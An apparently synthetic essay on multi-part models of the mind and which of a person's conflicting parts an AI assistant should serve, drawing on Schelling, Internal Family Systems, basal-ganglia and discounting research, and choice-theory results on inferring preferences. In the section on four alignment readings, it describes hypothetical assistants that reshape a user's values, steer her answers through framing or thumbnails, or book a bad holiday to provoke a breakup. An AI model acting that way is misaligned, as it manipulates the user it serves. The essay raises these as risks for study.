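# Humans as collections of parts, and which part an AI should serve

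## What does it mean to say that a person has several parts, and why does it matter for AI?

Multi-part models of mind describe a person as a collection of drives, selves or processes that can disagree, rather than as one agent with one set of goals. Economists, psychologists, therapists and computer scientists have all proposed versions. These models matter for AI alignment, the technical project of making AI systems reliably act on the values of one or more people, because alignment proposals usually start from what a person wants. If a person's parts want different things, somebody has to decide which part the AI should serve or how to combine what the parts want.

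Suppose Ana has an AI assistant that controls her phone. At 9 a.m. she tells it to block a video app after 11 p.m. At 11:30 p.m. she tells it to lift the block. Both instructions are clear and both come from Ana. Her circumstances haven't changed since the morning, and she still has to get up at seven. Whether the assistant lifts the block or keeps it, it goes against one of her instructions.

The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar case in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982). He asks for a hotel room without a television because he knows he will want to watch the late movie. He distinguished this from ordinary changes of mood. Someone who wants company at dinner and solitude at breakfast is not in conflict with himself, because at breakfast he is happy that he will have company at dinner. Ana, however, wants in the morning to stop herself from doing what she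 will want to do at night. Schelling then asked what a helper should do when someone requests help in constraining his future behaviour, then withdraws the request when the time comes. He thought that most bystanders side with the earlier self in familiar cases, such as the drinker who handed over his car keys while sober. But he noticed a bias in his own thinking about people who won't get out of bed. He wrote only when awake, so his writing left out the view of the self that preferred bed.

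### One person, one set of preferences

A preference ranks one outcome above another. A utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Mathematicians have proved that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, a utility function can represent them, and the person then chooses as if maximising its expected value. Researchers can infer preferences from what someone chooses (revealed preference) or from what she reports (stated preference). Ana's case is hard to classify this way because she stated one wish in the morning and a contrary one at night, and each instruction was also a choice.

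Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, identify a view that they call preference matching: an AI aligned with a single person should act so as to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. The common training methods build on something like it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers, and developers fit a reward function to their choices and train the model to score well on it. Nobody assumes that people choose perfectly. The most common model of choice allows for noise:

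P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

A person is more likely to choose option c the higher its expected utility. The parameter β sets how reliably she picks the better option, from choosing at random when β = 0 to nearly always doing so when β is large.

Suppose that over ten days Ana asks for the block every morning and overrides it on seven nights. If we fit the formula to the nights alone, with β set to 1, watching comes out ahead of sleeping by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If we also count the ten mornings as choices for sleep, the tally becomes 13 to 7 for sleep, which comes out ahead by ln(13/7), or about 0.62. In this second fit, the seven nights are noise around a mild preference for sleep. But Ana may have firmly wanted sleep in the morning and firmly wanted the videos at night, in which case the 0.62 figure mostly reflects how many observations came from each time of day.

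Economists assumed that each person is a single agent before alignment researchers did. Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, remarked that the consumer in economics textbooks is always a single person. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, give a rough count for alignment. They read 94 much-cited papers and found that 87% used utility maximisation and 82% let preferences stand in for values. They also report that 53% treated values as static, but that figure is unreliable because their annotators agreed on the question only 51% of the time. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) criticises the assumption more directly, arguing that current AI treats the user as having a single preference vector and smooths over her differences as inconsistency.

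A researcher can model a person with a utility function without believing that people are unified. *The self-unalignment problem*, an essay that mostly sets out the ideas of the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, acknowledges that most people in the field would call humans messy. It argues against leaving this messiness for later, because assistants already have to deal with people who are in conflict with themselves.

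### The main families of model

The alignment literature usually calls a part a subagent. Kaj Sotala, who has written a long series of essays on subagents, describes one as a component of the mind that acts independently and may have its own goals and beliefs. In his *Sequence introduction*, he calls the view of a person as a single goal-directed agent a "leaky abstraction", a simplification that works until the underlying details affect the result. The models differ a good deal over what those details are.

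Schelling's parts are selves at different times. As a boy, inspired by a film about Antarctica, he resolved to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. He made that decision at bedtime, when he was warm. When he woke up cold in the night, he cursed the boy who had made it and swore to put the blanket back the next day, but at the next bedtime he was warm and went without it again. Schelling claimed only that people behave *as if* two selves took turns. He also considered whether a single self that discounts the future steeply could explain such behavior. He found this strained, because someone who scratches his hives, knowing that the itch will get worse, would need a discount rate of 100% per hour or per minute.

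Dual-process theories divide thinking into two kinds. Evans, in *Dual Process Theories of Thinking and Reasoning*, describes type 1 processes as fast, automatic and high in capacity, and type 2 as slow, controlled and low in capacity. Some theorists think the two run in parallel. Others think the fast processes supply a default response, which stands unless slower reasoning intervenes, and *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* takes this view. On this account, Ana reaches for the app by default unless slower reasoning stops her. The older labels "System 1" and "System 2" suggest two inner characters, and according to Sotala, several psychologists have dropped them as misleading.

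Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, divided the mind into much smaller parts. In his "society of mind", intelligence comes from the connections among a great many small agents, each mindless on its own and about as complex as a simple computer subroutine. *Examining the Society of Mind* warns that these agents are narrow specialists, unlike the general-purpose members of a human society. One agent might respond to the time on the clock, but none wants Ana to sleep well.

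Internal Family Systems, a school of psychotherapy, describes parts that are much more like people. Exiles hold painful memories, and protectors keep that pain out of awareness. Protectors called managers arrange life so that nothing triggers the pain, while those called firefighters suppress it once something has. A therapist of this school might see Ana's late videos as the work of a firefighter and her morning rule as the work of a manager. *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems* (Ally, Veltz and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts in less personal terms, as self-organizing patterns of emotion, thought and behaviour, and distinguishes them from a compassionate core consciousness, the Self.

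In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*, Sotala tries to rebuild the therapy's model without treating the parts as little people. He designs an imaginary robot whose subagents send thoughts and intentions into a shared workspace, roughly equivalent to consciousness. At each step, a lottery picks one item, with each item's chance proportional to its votes. An intention that stays in the workspace for several steps becomes an action. Another subagent then composes an account in which a single "I" did everything.

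Kulveit's own model comes from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and acts to make the predictions come true. He suggests that many subsystems each track one variable, such as hunger or social status, "predict" a desirable level for it, and send an error signal that creates pressure to act when reality falls short. If he is right, a utility function may describe one subsystem fairly well but the whole person badly, because the person's behaviour results from interactions among subsystems. He offers this as a best guess and says he has no formal training in neuroscience.

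| Model | Do the parts coexist or take turns? | How much of an agent is each part? |
|---|---|---|
| Schelling's selves | They take turns | A whole person while in command |
| Fast and slow processes | They coexist, or the slow one corrects the fast one | A kind of processing, with no goals of its own |
| Minsky's agents | They coexist | A mindless specialist |
| Internal Family Systems | They coexist, though one can take over | Close to a small personality; in Sotala's robot, a learned mechanism |
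| Kulveit's subsystems | They coexist | Goal-directed but narrow |

The two columns make a practical difference to the assistant, whether the parts in these models are real or only a convenient way of describing behaviour. If Ana's selves take turns, then at 11:30 the one who asked for the block is gone until morning, and the assistant is like a person who made a promise to someone now absent. If the parts coexist, the wish for sleep is still there at 11:30 but is outweighed, so a reminder might be enough to revive it. The other column affects what anyone could owe a part. A part with beliefs and plans might bargain, or have a complaint when it gets nothing, but it is hard to see how a subroutine could do either. Sotala allows for something in between, where "parts" are different sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time.

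### Four things an AI could be aligned with

In Kulveit's toy version of a person, there are parts with different goals, a model of the world that the parts share, and an aggregation mechanism that turns what the parts want into action. Asking an AI to do what such a person wants is ambiguous, and Kulveit distinguishes four readings. These often lead to the same action. Every part of Ana presumably agrees that she shouldn't die a horrible death, so an assistant could get that right on any reading. At 11:30, however, the different readings would have the assistant do different things.

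On the simplest reading, the AI follows the output of the person's internal aggregation without asking her any questions. Kulveit includes here the proposals that train an AI to do what a person would approve of. Ana's assistant would set the block at nine, when her parts on balance favor it, and lift it at 11:30, when they no longer do. Each time, it would disregard the losing part. Another danger is that a capable system could learn how the parts interact and change the balance between them to make approval easier to get. *The self-unalignment problem* gives the example of a user who asks for help being more productive at work, which an assistant could provide by making her care less about her friends, family and art. Similarly, Ana's assistant could end the nightly argument between her parts by gradually making her enjoy videos less.

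The AI could instead ask the person what she wants. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a machine starts out uncertain about a person's goals and learns them by interacting with her. But somebody has to choose the question, and two honest questions can lead to different answers. If the assistant asks Ana at 11:30 whether she would like to watch something, she says yes. If it first asks how she wants to feel in tomorrow's meeting, and then whether to keep the block, she may well say to keep it.

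Sotala's lottery shows how this could work. Suppose the intention to watch has six votes and the intention to sleep has four, so watching has a 60% chance of taking the workspace at each step. Mentioning the meeting triggers a fear of looking unprepared, which adds three votes for sleep and lowers the chance for watching to 6 in 13, or 46%. These numbers are invented, but wording does change answers. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its results as survival rates than as death rates. Expressed preferences also shifted with whether researchers asked people to choose between options, rate them or price them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that people partly construct their preferences while answering, which is a different explanation from the question activating a hidden part. Either way, the assistant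 can influence the answer from Ana that it will then obey. Kulveit points out that it doesn't need to ask a question to do this if it can act in ways that draw a reaction from one part. For example, it could show Ana a thumbnail of the next episode.

A more ambitious reading considers the whole system, including how it combines the parts' wishes. A large neural network might learn from how Ana behaves in the morning and at night, what she regrets, and how the struggle between her parts usually goes, and so predict what she would want. But even a good prediction doesn't settle what the assistant should do about the block. The assistant could simulate the parts with more time and computing power than Ana has, and act on whatever they decide. Kulveit worries that the parts may not grow in proportion. Ana's long-range planning could gain a great deal from extra thinking time and her wish to unwind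 very little, so the planning part would win because of how the simulation scaled. The result could also be far from anything she asked for. In another example from the essay, a user wants a holiday destination for herself and her partner. The AI simulates years of her inner dialogue, concludes that she really wants to break up, and books somewhere horrible to provoke the quarrel. Kulveit also raises the moral risk that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

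The last reading, which is indirect, defines an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what the person wants it to do, and leaves the AI to work out what that means. Ana's assistant might reasonably begin by asking which Ana she wants it to obey. In the morning she says that the morning instruction should stand, whatever she says later, but at 11:30 she says that she is an adult and the decision is hers to make now. If the assistant adopted either answer and then checked with the Ana it had chosen to obey, she would tell it that it had chosen correctly. Kulveit suspected that an indirectly defined AI might settle on one part of a person in this way, and he saw no guarantee that there is only one stable outcome.

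## Are the parts real, or only a way of describing behaviour?

Kulveit's worry that an AI might settle on one part of a person makes sense only if people have parts to settle on. Brains do have components that do different jobs. Ana's visual cortex processes what she sees and her hippocampus helps her remember it, but she could still have one set of preferences. That would be in doubt if her brain contained separate systems with goals of their own, which competed to control what she does. Neuroscientists have good evidence that possible actions compete, but much weaker evidence that the competitors have goals.

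### Bidding for the muscles

A hungry animal that sees a predator cannot eat and run away at the same time, so something has to determine which it does. Peter Redgrave and colleagues proposed that vertebrates solve this problem with the basal ganglia, a group of connected structures deep in the brain. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* describes them as a central switch between systems that need the same muscles, such as those for feeding and defence.

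The process starts when a system sends what *A New Framework for Cortico-Striatal Plasticity* calls an "action request" to the striatum, where signals enter the basal ganglia. The request is a pattern of nerve activity that encodes an action, and the overall level of activity represents how urgent the action is. Each request has its own channel, and the channels run in parallel. Output structures hold every action back with steady inhibition, and an action goes ahead when the inhibition in its channel falls far enough. Loops running back from the basal ganglia dampen the competing systems, so a small difference between requests tends to grow.

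Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* illustrates this with a diner in Jurassic Park. While the diner eats, the hunger system's winning bids inhibit the threat system. Then two velociraptors charge in through the window. The threat system becomes much more active, and its bid for running away starts to inhibit the hunger system, which increases the threat system's lead. Running is no longer inhibited, eating is, and the diner jumps up from the table.

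The bidders in this account need not be agents. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* describes a robot that selects actions in this way, and lists what a good selection mechanism must do: favour the best-supported competitor, allow only one act at a time, stop the losers from interfering, and switch cleanly. It calls the competitors "programs". A program can have a strong or weak claim on the robot's wheels without wanting anything or knowing that it has rivals. Sotala warns that he is about to "drastically simplify things" before he calls a habit, checking the phone when bored, a subagent. This subagent is just a neural pattern that reacts to boredom with an intention to pick up the phone.

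He also suggests that the brain gives some bids extra weight when more is at stake, so that the whole process resembles an expected utility calculation. If so, bidding fits one agent with many inputs about as well as it fits a committee.

### Habit and planning

At 11:30 Ana may open the video app because she has done so on a hundred other nights, or because she has thought about what she would enjoy. Psychologists call an action habitual if a cue triggers it directly and goal-directed if it depends on the outcome the person expects. Researchers tell the two apart in animals by changing how much the animal values the outcome. For example, they let a rat that has learned to press a lever for food eat its fill, then give it the lever again. If the rat keeps pressing when it no longer wants the food, the pressing is a habit.

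Redgrave and colleagues, whom Sotala quotes, say that long training and stress favour habit, while surprises favour goal-directed control. A driver on a familiar road can rely on habit until someone steps out in front of the car.

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) looked for both kinds of control operating at once. They scanned 17 people who each did about 200 trials of a two-step task. On each trial, the participant first chose between two options, A and B. A led to a blue screen 70% of the time and to a green screen otherwise, and B did the reverse. On the second screen, the participant chose between two more options, each with some chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly, so there was always something to learn.

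Unusual trials help distinguish two kinds of learner. Suppose someone picks A, lands on green against the odds, and wins. A "model-free" learner, which just repeats whatever paid off, will pick A again. A "model-based" learner, which uses knowledge of the task's structure, will switch to B, because B is more likely to lead to green. If the win raises this learner's estimate of the green screen's value by 1, its estimate for A rises by only 0.3, while its estimate for B rises by 0.7.

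People did some of each. Their choices fitted a weighted average of the two kinds of estimate:

Q = w · Q(model-based) + (1 − w) · Q(model-free)

The median w was 0.39, which leaves 61% of the weight on the model-free side. Individuals varied a good deal. Fourteen of the 17 tended to repeat choices that had been rewarded, and ten showed the planner's pattern. According to *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, much of the later work on humans also found that a mixture explains choices better than either method alone. But the 61% can't be assumed to hold for people in general, because the original task gave participants little incentive to plan, as *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* points out. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* discusses a rival explanation, that what looks like habit could come from choosing whole sequences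 of actions at once.

Unlike the evidence so far, the brain scans counted against two separate systems. Daw and colleagues reasoned that if two systems compute values separately, a signal from one should diverge from behaviour whenever the other influences the choice. They expected to find a purely model-free signal in the ventral striatum, an area that responds when rewards are better or worse than predicted. Instead the signal reflected both kinds of estimate, and it was more model-based in people whose choices were more model-based. They concluded that their results challenge the idea of a separate model-free learner. A scan averages over many neurons, so it could blur two neighbouring systems together. Still, the signal was mixed in the area most likely to hold a separate habit system's values.

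### One valuation system or two?

A second dispute is closer to Ana's case because it concerns choices between rewards now and rewards later. Many people would take $10 today over $11 tomorrow, but would rather have $11 in a year and a day than $10 in a year. In one popular formula, a reward of u is worth u if it comes now and βδᵗu after a delay of t, where β is below 1. The β is a one-off penalty for any delay, and the δ is ordinary discounting. Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. Then $11 tomorrow is worth $7.70, less than $10 today. If both sums are at least a year away, both carry the penalty, so the $11 is worth $7.70 and the $10 is worth $7.00.

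A single system could follow this formula, but McClure and colleagues suspected in 2004 that β and δ came from different parts of the brain. They scanned 14 people who chose between a smaller, earlier sum and a larger one at least two weeks later. The amounts ranged from $5 to $40, and participants received one of their choices for real. The ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and some related areas were more active when one of the options was money today. Areas in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active for every choice, whatever the delay. When people turned down money today, these areas were more active than the first group. McClure and colleagues concluded that impatience came from one system and patience from another.

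Another explanation is that these areas track value of any kind, and respond more to immediate money because most people value it more than later money. To separate the two explanations, Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Value During Intertemporal Choice*, kept the immediate option at $20 and varied the size and delay of the alternative. They estimated how much each delayed sum was worth to each person from that person's choices, then looked for brain activity that rose and fell with that value. They found it in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex. McClure and colleagues had assigned these areas to the impatient system, but here the activity followed the value of money that was weeks or months away. The study scanned only ten people, so it did not settle the question.

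Some later work favoured a special role for immediacy. In *Delay discounting without decision-making*, participants saw rewards without having to choose between them, and the medial prefrontal cortex, ventral striatum and amygdala did not respond differently to delays of 10 and 100 days.

The most thorough comparison so far, *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting* (Lakhani, Souther and colleagues, 2026), combined 80 studies with 3,235 participants. Of the studies that looked for activity tracking subjective value, 62.5% reported a peak within 10 millimetres of the same spot in the striatum. Together, the studies that compared impatient choices with patient ones did not show the pattern that the two-system theory predicts. The largest cluster for patient choices was in the motor cortex, because most of the studies behind it had told people to pick the later reward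 with the right middle finger. Lakhani and colleagues also found 20 studies in which impatient choices produced no significant extra activity anywhere, compared with two that found no significant activity tracking subjective value.

Kable co-wrote the meta-analysis, so it isn't a neutral assessment of a dispute he is part of. But the team registered its method in advance, and the result held under a second statistical method and when clinical samples were removed. A bigger limitation is that the method counts where effects appear and ignores how large they are, so it could miss small differences spread across the brain. *Multivariate analysis differentiates intertemporal choices in both value and cognitive control network* (Ye and Wang, 2023) used a technique more sensitive to such patterns and found that activity in both the control network and the value network helped to tell different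 choices apart.

These findings fit together if one network represents what the options are worth and others become more active when the choice is hard. Lakhani and colleagues found that the networks once thought to produce patience responded reliably to difficulty. That is a real division of labour, but it doesn't put Ana's wish for sleep in one part of the brain and her wish for videos in another.

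### Learners built from several selves

Separate goals might still be a good way to design a mind, in which case evolution could have favoured them. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using simulated creatures on a grid. Each creature had four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or body water, which started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. The levels fell a little at every step, and the creature raised them by moving to places rich in the matching resource. It saw only the squares around it and had 30,000 steps to learn.

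One design was a single neural network that learned from one combined reward. The other had four networks, each rewarded for meeting only one need. Each of the four networks scored the four possible moves, and the creature usually took the move with the highest total score. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so the modular design's advantage did not come from being larger.

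Learners of this kind normally have to move at random for a while, or they settle for the first tolerable routine they find. The single network did better the longer this random period lasted, up to 10,000 steps. The modular creature did as well as the best single networks, or better, with practically no random period. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network leads the creature into situations unfamiliar to the others, so the food network also learns from a trip for water.

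Halfway through some runs they fixed one internal level at 20, far above its target. The modular creature kept its other three levels steady, whereas the single network lost control of them and didn't clearly recover. This looks like a strong argument for separate selves, but part of it may come from the way the experiment combined the needs. The single network's reward was the fall in this quantity:

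D = √(Σ |target − level|⁴)

If only one level is off target, by 1, correcting it gives a reward of 1. Once another level is stuck 15 away from its target, that level adds 50,625 under the square root, and correcting the same error gives a reward of about 0.002. The single network therefore had almost nothing to gain from correcting its other levels. The modules were unaffected, because each one's reward did not depend on the others. A single network rewarded with the plain sum of the modules' rewards would have been a fairer comparison.

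The journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), covered more environments and found that modular creatures also coped better as the number of needs grew. It suggests this advantage may explain why people have long described themselves as having multiple selves.

Later papers have discussed the result without rerunning the experiment. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, summarises it as a gain in efficiency in complex environments. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites it as evidence for keeping objectives separate, but concedes that having several drives doesn't rule out a single reward. A fixed formula can combine the drives, and if their weights change with the situation, the formula can include the situation as an input.

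Modules can also help without having different goals. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, simulated agents with separate modules for working out where they were, judging how good that position was and choosing a movement learned faster than unified agents and behaved more like macaques. The unified agents generalised worse even after ten times as much training. So even if brains are modular because modularity helps, the modules could all be doing steps of the same job.

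### The case against calling them agents

The popular division into System 1 and System 2 has the same weakness as the two-system account of delayed rewards. *Time Overestimation Devalues Future Rewards*, a 2026 study, follows the usual practice of linking the automatic system to impulsive choices and the deliberate one to long-term benefits. Critics object that these properties don't always occur together. Someone who flosses every night without thinking about it is acting automatically and for the long term. If Ana spends ten minutes working out how to get around the block on her phone, she is reasoning slowly and carefully so that she can watch videos.

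A broader objection is that it doesn't help to call the brain's components agents, even if they have different abilities and tendencies. Saying that Ana's habit "wants" the app predicts nothing more than saying that the phone triggers the habit, and it raises odd questions about what the habit deserves. There are also simpler ways to explain conflicting behaviour. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* describes the brain as one general learner whose objectives are adjusted by simple regulatory loops, mostly controlled by the hypothalamus. On this account, Ana's behaviour when she is tired at 11:30 comes from the same learner with different settings, not from one part of her overruling another.

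Defenders can accept nearly all of this. In *You are both one self and many selves*, Roelofs distinguishes the personas that emerge from someone's mental processes from the substrate underneath, and argues that personas can conflict while the substrate remains unified. If that is right, failing to find two organs in a brain scan is little evidence about whether Ana has two selves. Describing someone in terms of parts can also be useful. In a passage that Sotala quotes, Minsky describes getting sleepy while working on a problem and keeping himself going by imagining that a rival was about to solve it. He described this as Work using Anger to stop Sleep. "Minsky wanted to work" would leave out that wanting to work wasn't enough to keep him awake, and that he used anger to do it.

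I find this reply convincing for therapy and self-management, but an AI that acts for someone needs more from it.

 

*Selection processes for subagents* points out that if people's values really come from something like a market of subagents, making every subagent smarter and better at communicating might not produce a whole that wants what the person would want. That problem arises only if the parts pursue goals of their own. If "parts" is just a convenient way to talk about one changeable learner, the person is the only thing the AI could make smarter.

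### What would show that a part is an agent?

A good fit between Ana's behaviour and a model with several agents wouldn't show that the parts are real, because more than one decomposition can fit the same behaviour. Better evidence would come from changing something and seeing what adapts. Suppose Ana deletes the video app. If she was opening it out of habit, her thumb may go to the empty space on the screen and the urge may fade. If she gets up and fetches her laptop, something in her is pursuing entertainment by any available means.

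That would show that Ana has a goal at 11:30, but not that a second goal is active alongside it. To test for a second goal, researchers could extend the test that Daw and colleagues used, looking for a signal that tracks the value of sleep even while she is watching and that drops if her morning meeting is cancelled. Strengthening the signal should then affect many choices that bear on sleep, such as whether she has a late coffee, but not unrelated choices. Evidence that one part acted on information the rest of her lacked would be stronger still, which is why split-brain patients matter to this debate.

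Agents also anticipate one another. The clearest example in Ana's case is the block. At 9 a.m. she predicts what she will do at 11:30 and acts to prevent it. But she does this with all of her memory and reasoning, so it supports Schelling's picture of a whole person at odds with her later self much better than it supports the idea of a small agent in her brain.

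## Can an observer work out the parts from behaviour?

Researchers could look for Ana's parts by scanning her brain or changing her evening routine. Her assistant has only a record of what she taps and when. A long enough record would let it predict her well, but very different sets of parts could produce the same record.

### The diner and the frog's legs

In an example Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published in 1957, a diner picks chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but picks steak when it also offers frog's legs. He breaks a rule called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that someone who picks an option from a menu still picks it when other options are removed. No single ranking of the three dishes fits both choices, because the first puts chicken above steak and the second puts steak above chicken.

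The diner may still have only one set of preferences. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, mention the economist Amartya Sen's explanation that the diner learns about the restaurant from its menu. A restaurant that serves frog's legs probably has a good cook. If the diner prefers a good steak to chicken and chicken to a bad steak, those preferences explain both choices.

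Another explanation is that he has two parts, a cautious one that takes over when the menu is plain and an adventurous one that takes over otherwise. Or both parts may be present at once and reach a compromise. De Clippel and Eliaz, in *Reason-based choice*, explain people's tendency to pick the middle option as a bargain between selves that rank the options differently. This could also explain the diner's choice, if one self wants the safest dish, another wants the most exotic, and steak is in between once frog's legs are available.

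A friend could test Sen's explanation by telling the diner that the cook is excellent and seeing whether he now orders steak from the short menu. But someone with only a list of menus and orders could not tell which explanation was right.

### How many orderings does it take?

Kalai and colleagues asked how many rankings an observer needs to explain someone's choices. Suppose there are N options, and the observer knows what the person would pick from every possible menu of them. A set of rankings explains her choices if, for each menu, at least one ranking puts her pick above everything else on that menu. N rankings are always enough, since each option can come first in one of them. Kalai and colleagues proved that N − 1 are also enough.

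The proof starts with an option b that the person does not pick from the full menu. For each of the other N − 1 options, we write an ordering that puts that option first and b second. If she picks something other than b from some menu, the ordering with that option first explains her choice. If she picks b, the menu must lack some other option x, because she doesn't pick b from the full menu. The ordering with x first and b second then explains her choice, because it ranks b highest among the available options.

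For the diner, b can be chicken. One ordering is then steak, chicken, frog's legs, and the other is frog's legs, chicken, steak. Under the second, he ordered chicken because frog's legs, his first choice, weren't available. The two orderings would also fit anything else he might have ordered, except chicken from the full menu, so their fit tells us almost nothing about him.

Kalai and colleagues also proved that as N grows, almost all patterns of choice need the full N − 1 orderings. Suppose N − 2 were enough for some pattern. Then at least two options, a and b, are not ranked first in any of them. Take a menu with a, b and the top option of every ordering that ranks a above b. None of the orderings can explain choosing a from this menu, because each ranks either b or its own top option above a. The same is true of every larger menu that includes these options. There are so many such menus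 that someone choosing at random would almost certainly pick a from at least one of them. With 20 options, less than 0.2% of patterns need fewer than 19 orderings, according to the formula in their proof.

This result gives every possible pattern equal weight, and most patterns look random. People are more regular than that, so it doesn't follow that someone choosing among 20 dishes has 19 parts. Kalai and colleagues suggest looking for the smallest number of orderings that explains the choices, and taking the explanation less seriously the larger that number is.

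The smallest set of orderings that explains someone's behaviour can miss the obvious explanation. A guest at a tea party might always take the second-largest slice of cake so as not to look greedy. With N slices, the smallest number of orderings that explains this habit is log₂N, rounded up. Four slices therefore need two orderings, and neither of the two below reflects the guest's manners. One ranks the second-largest slice first, then the largest, the smallest and the third-largest. The other ranks the third-largest first, then the smallest, the largest and the second-largest.

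Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale takes even more orderings. With N candidates, it takes more than N − 6√N, which is more than 40 for 100 candidates. As Kalai and colleagues note, a better explanation is that the voter balances two opposed considerations every time. Their method can't express this because it explains each choice by a single ordering. It suits Schelling's selves, which take turns, but not parts that compromise.

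An observer can also infer two parts when a single ranking of options would explain the behaviour. Suppose someone takes the most ethical option if any option meets a certain ethical standard, and otherwise does what is best for himself. His choices fit one ranking that puts the options meeting the standard first, ordered by how ethical they are, and then the rest, ordered by how much they benefit him. An observer could mistake this for a conscience and a selfish streak taking turns.

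Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, showed that even a complete theory of how selves' preferences turn into a decision typically can't be tested unless something limits the number of selves. The range of behaviour that such a theory is guaranteed to fit grows in proportion to the number of selves. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), showed that for a class of combination rules, with rare exceptions, at most five selves are needed to explain each "mistake". A mistake is roughly one occasion when someone breaks the rule that the diner broke. If Ana made four such mistakes, an observer could explain them all with 20 selves and have no reason to doubt the theory.

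### Goals and ways of pursuing them

These results assume that each part gets what it ranks highest whenever it is in control. But people make mistakes, and allowing for mistakes lets the observer explain the same behaviour in many more ways.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her skill, biases and bad habits. Her policy π specifies what she would do in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

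Every reward function is part of some compatible pair, because a planner can produce π whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs, which fit perfectly but explain nothing. The first combines a planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. The second combines a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function Rπ that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else. The third reverses both the greedy planner and Rπ, so the person always does what she least wants.

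A sensible pair has a reversed twin as well. If (p, R) fits, then so does (−p, −R), where −p does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Suppose, to keep things simple, that Ana sets the block every morning and asks to lift it every night. All the pairs in this table fit:

| Pair | What Ana wants | How she acts on it | What would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensible pair (p, R) | To be rested | Plans well in the morning, gives in to habit at night | Set the block and keep it |
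| Its reverse (−p, −R) | To be tired | Defeats herself in the morning, succeeds by accident at night | Refuse the block, or lift it |
| Ignores rewards (pπ, 0) | Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Nothing makes any difference |
| Greedy (pg, Rπ) | To set the block at nine and lift it at 11:30, each for its own sake | Does what she wants at every moment | Obey her both times |
| Anti-greedy (−pg, −Rπ) | Anything but what she does | Does the worst thing at every moment | Refuse her both times |

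More observation wouldn't help the assistant choose between them, because Armstrong and Mindermann already suppose that the observer knows the whole policy. They also apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best possible outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Dividing the reward function among several parts would make the problem harder, because the assistant would also have to work out how each part plans and how the parts share control.

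### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Suppose the shortest program for Ana's policy is a million bits long. Any compatible pair needs at least about a million bits, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. The pair whose planner ignores rewards needs a million bits for the policy and a few more for a reward of zero. It is therefore close to the simplest compatible pair, as are the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

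A sensible pair probably needs more, because it has to specify which of Ana's actions were mistakes and how bad each one was, and her behaviour doesn't contain that information. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's preferences would have to say how strong this effect is for wine and for chocolate, and how far it distorts what the person really thinks they are worth. People from different cultures make such judgements differently, and so does the same person on different occasions. This part of the argument is a conjecture, though, and nobody can prove it without first defining "sensible".

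The problem with the reversed pair doesn't depend on the conjecture. The reversed pair differs from the sensible one by only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether Ana wants to be rested or tired. The only technical way around this is to choose a strange programming language in which the sensible pair happens to have a very short name, but that would just build the answer into the choice of language.

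Looking for simplicity may well lead an observer to a useful structure in Ana's behaviour, but the observer still won't know which piece of that structure to call her preferences. Goals do make behaviour easier to describe. "She wants entertainment" is shorter than a list of everything Ana does after someone deletes the video app. But the shortest program for her policy can already use that pattern, and each degenerate pair can include the whole program.

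### Limiting the number of parts

Ambrus and Rozen's result suggests limiting the number of selves, and Kalai and colleagues call for more structure. They point out that two orderings seem a good explanation of the diner's choices partly because it is easy to say when each applies. It is also easy in Ana's case, where one ordering applies in the morning and the other late at night. But the orderings could just as well depend on whether she is rested or tired, or in company or alone. These rules would predict different choices on a night when she had slept all afternoon, so more varied data could rule some of them out.

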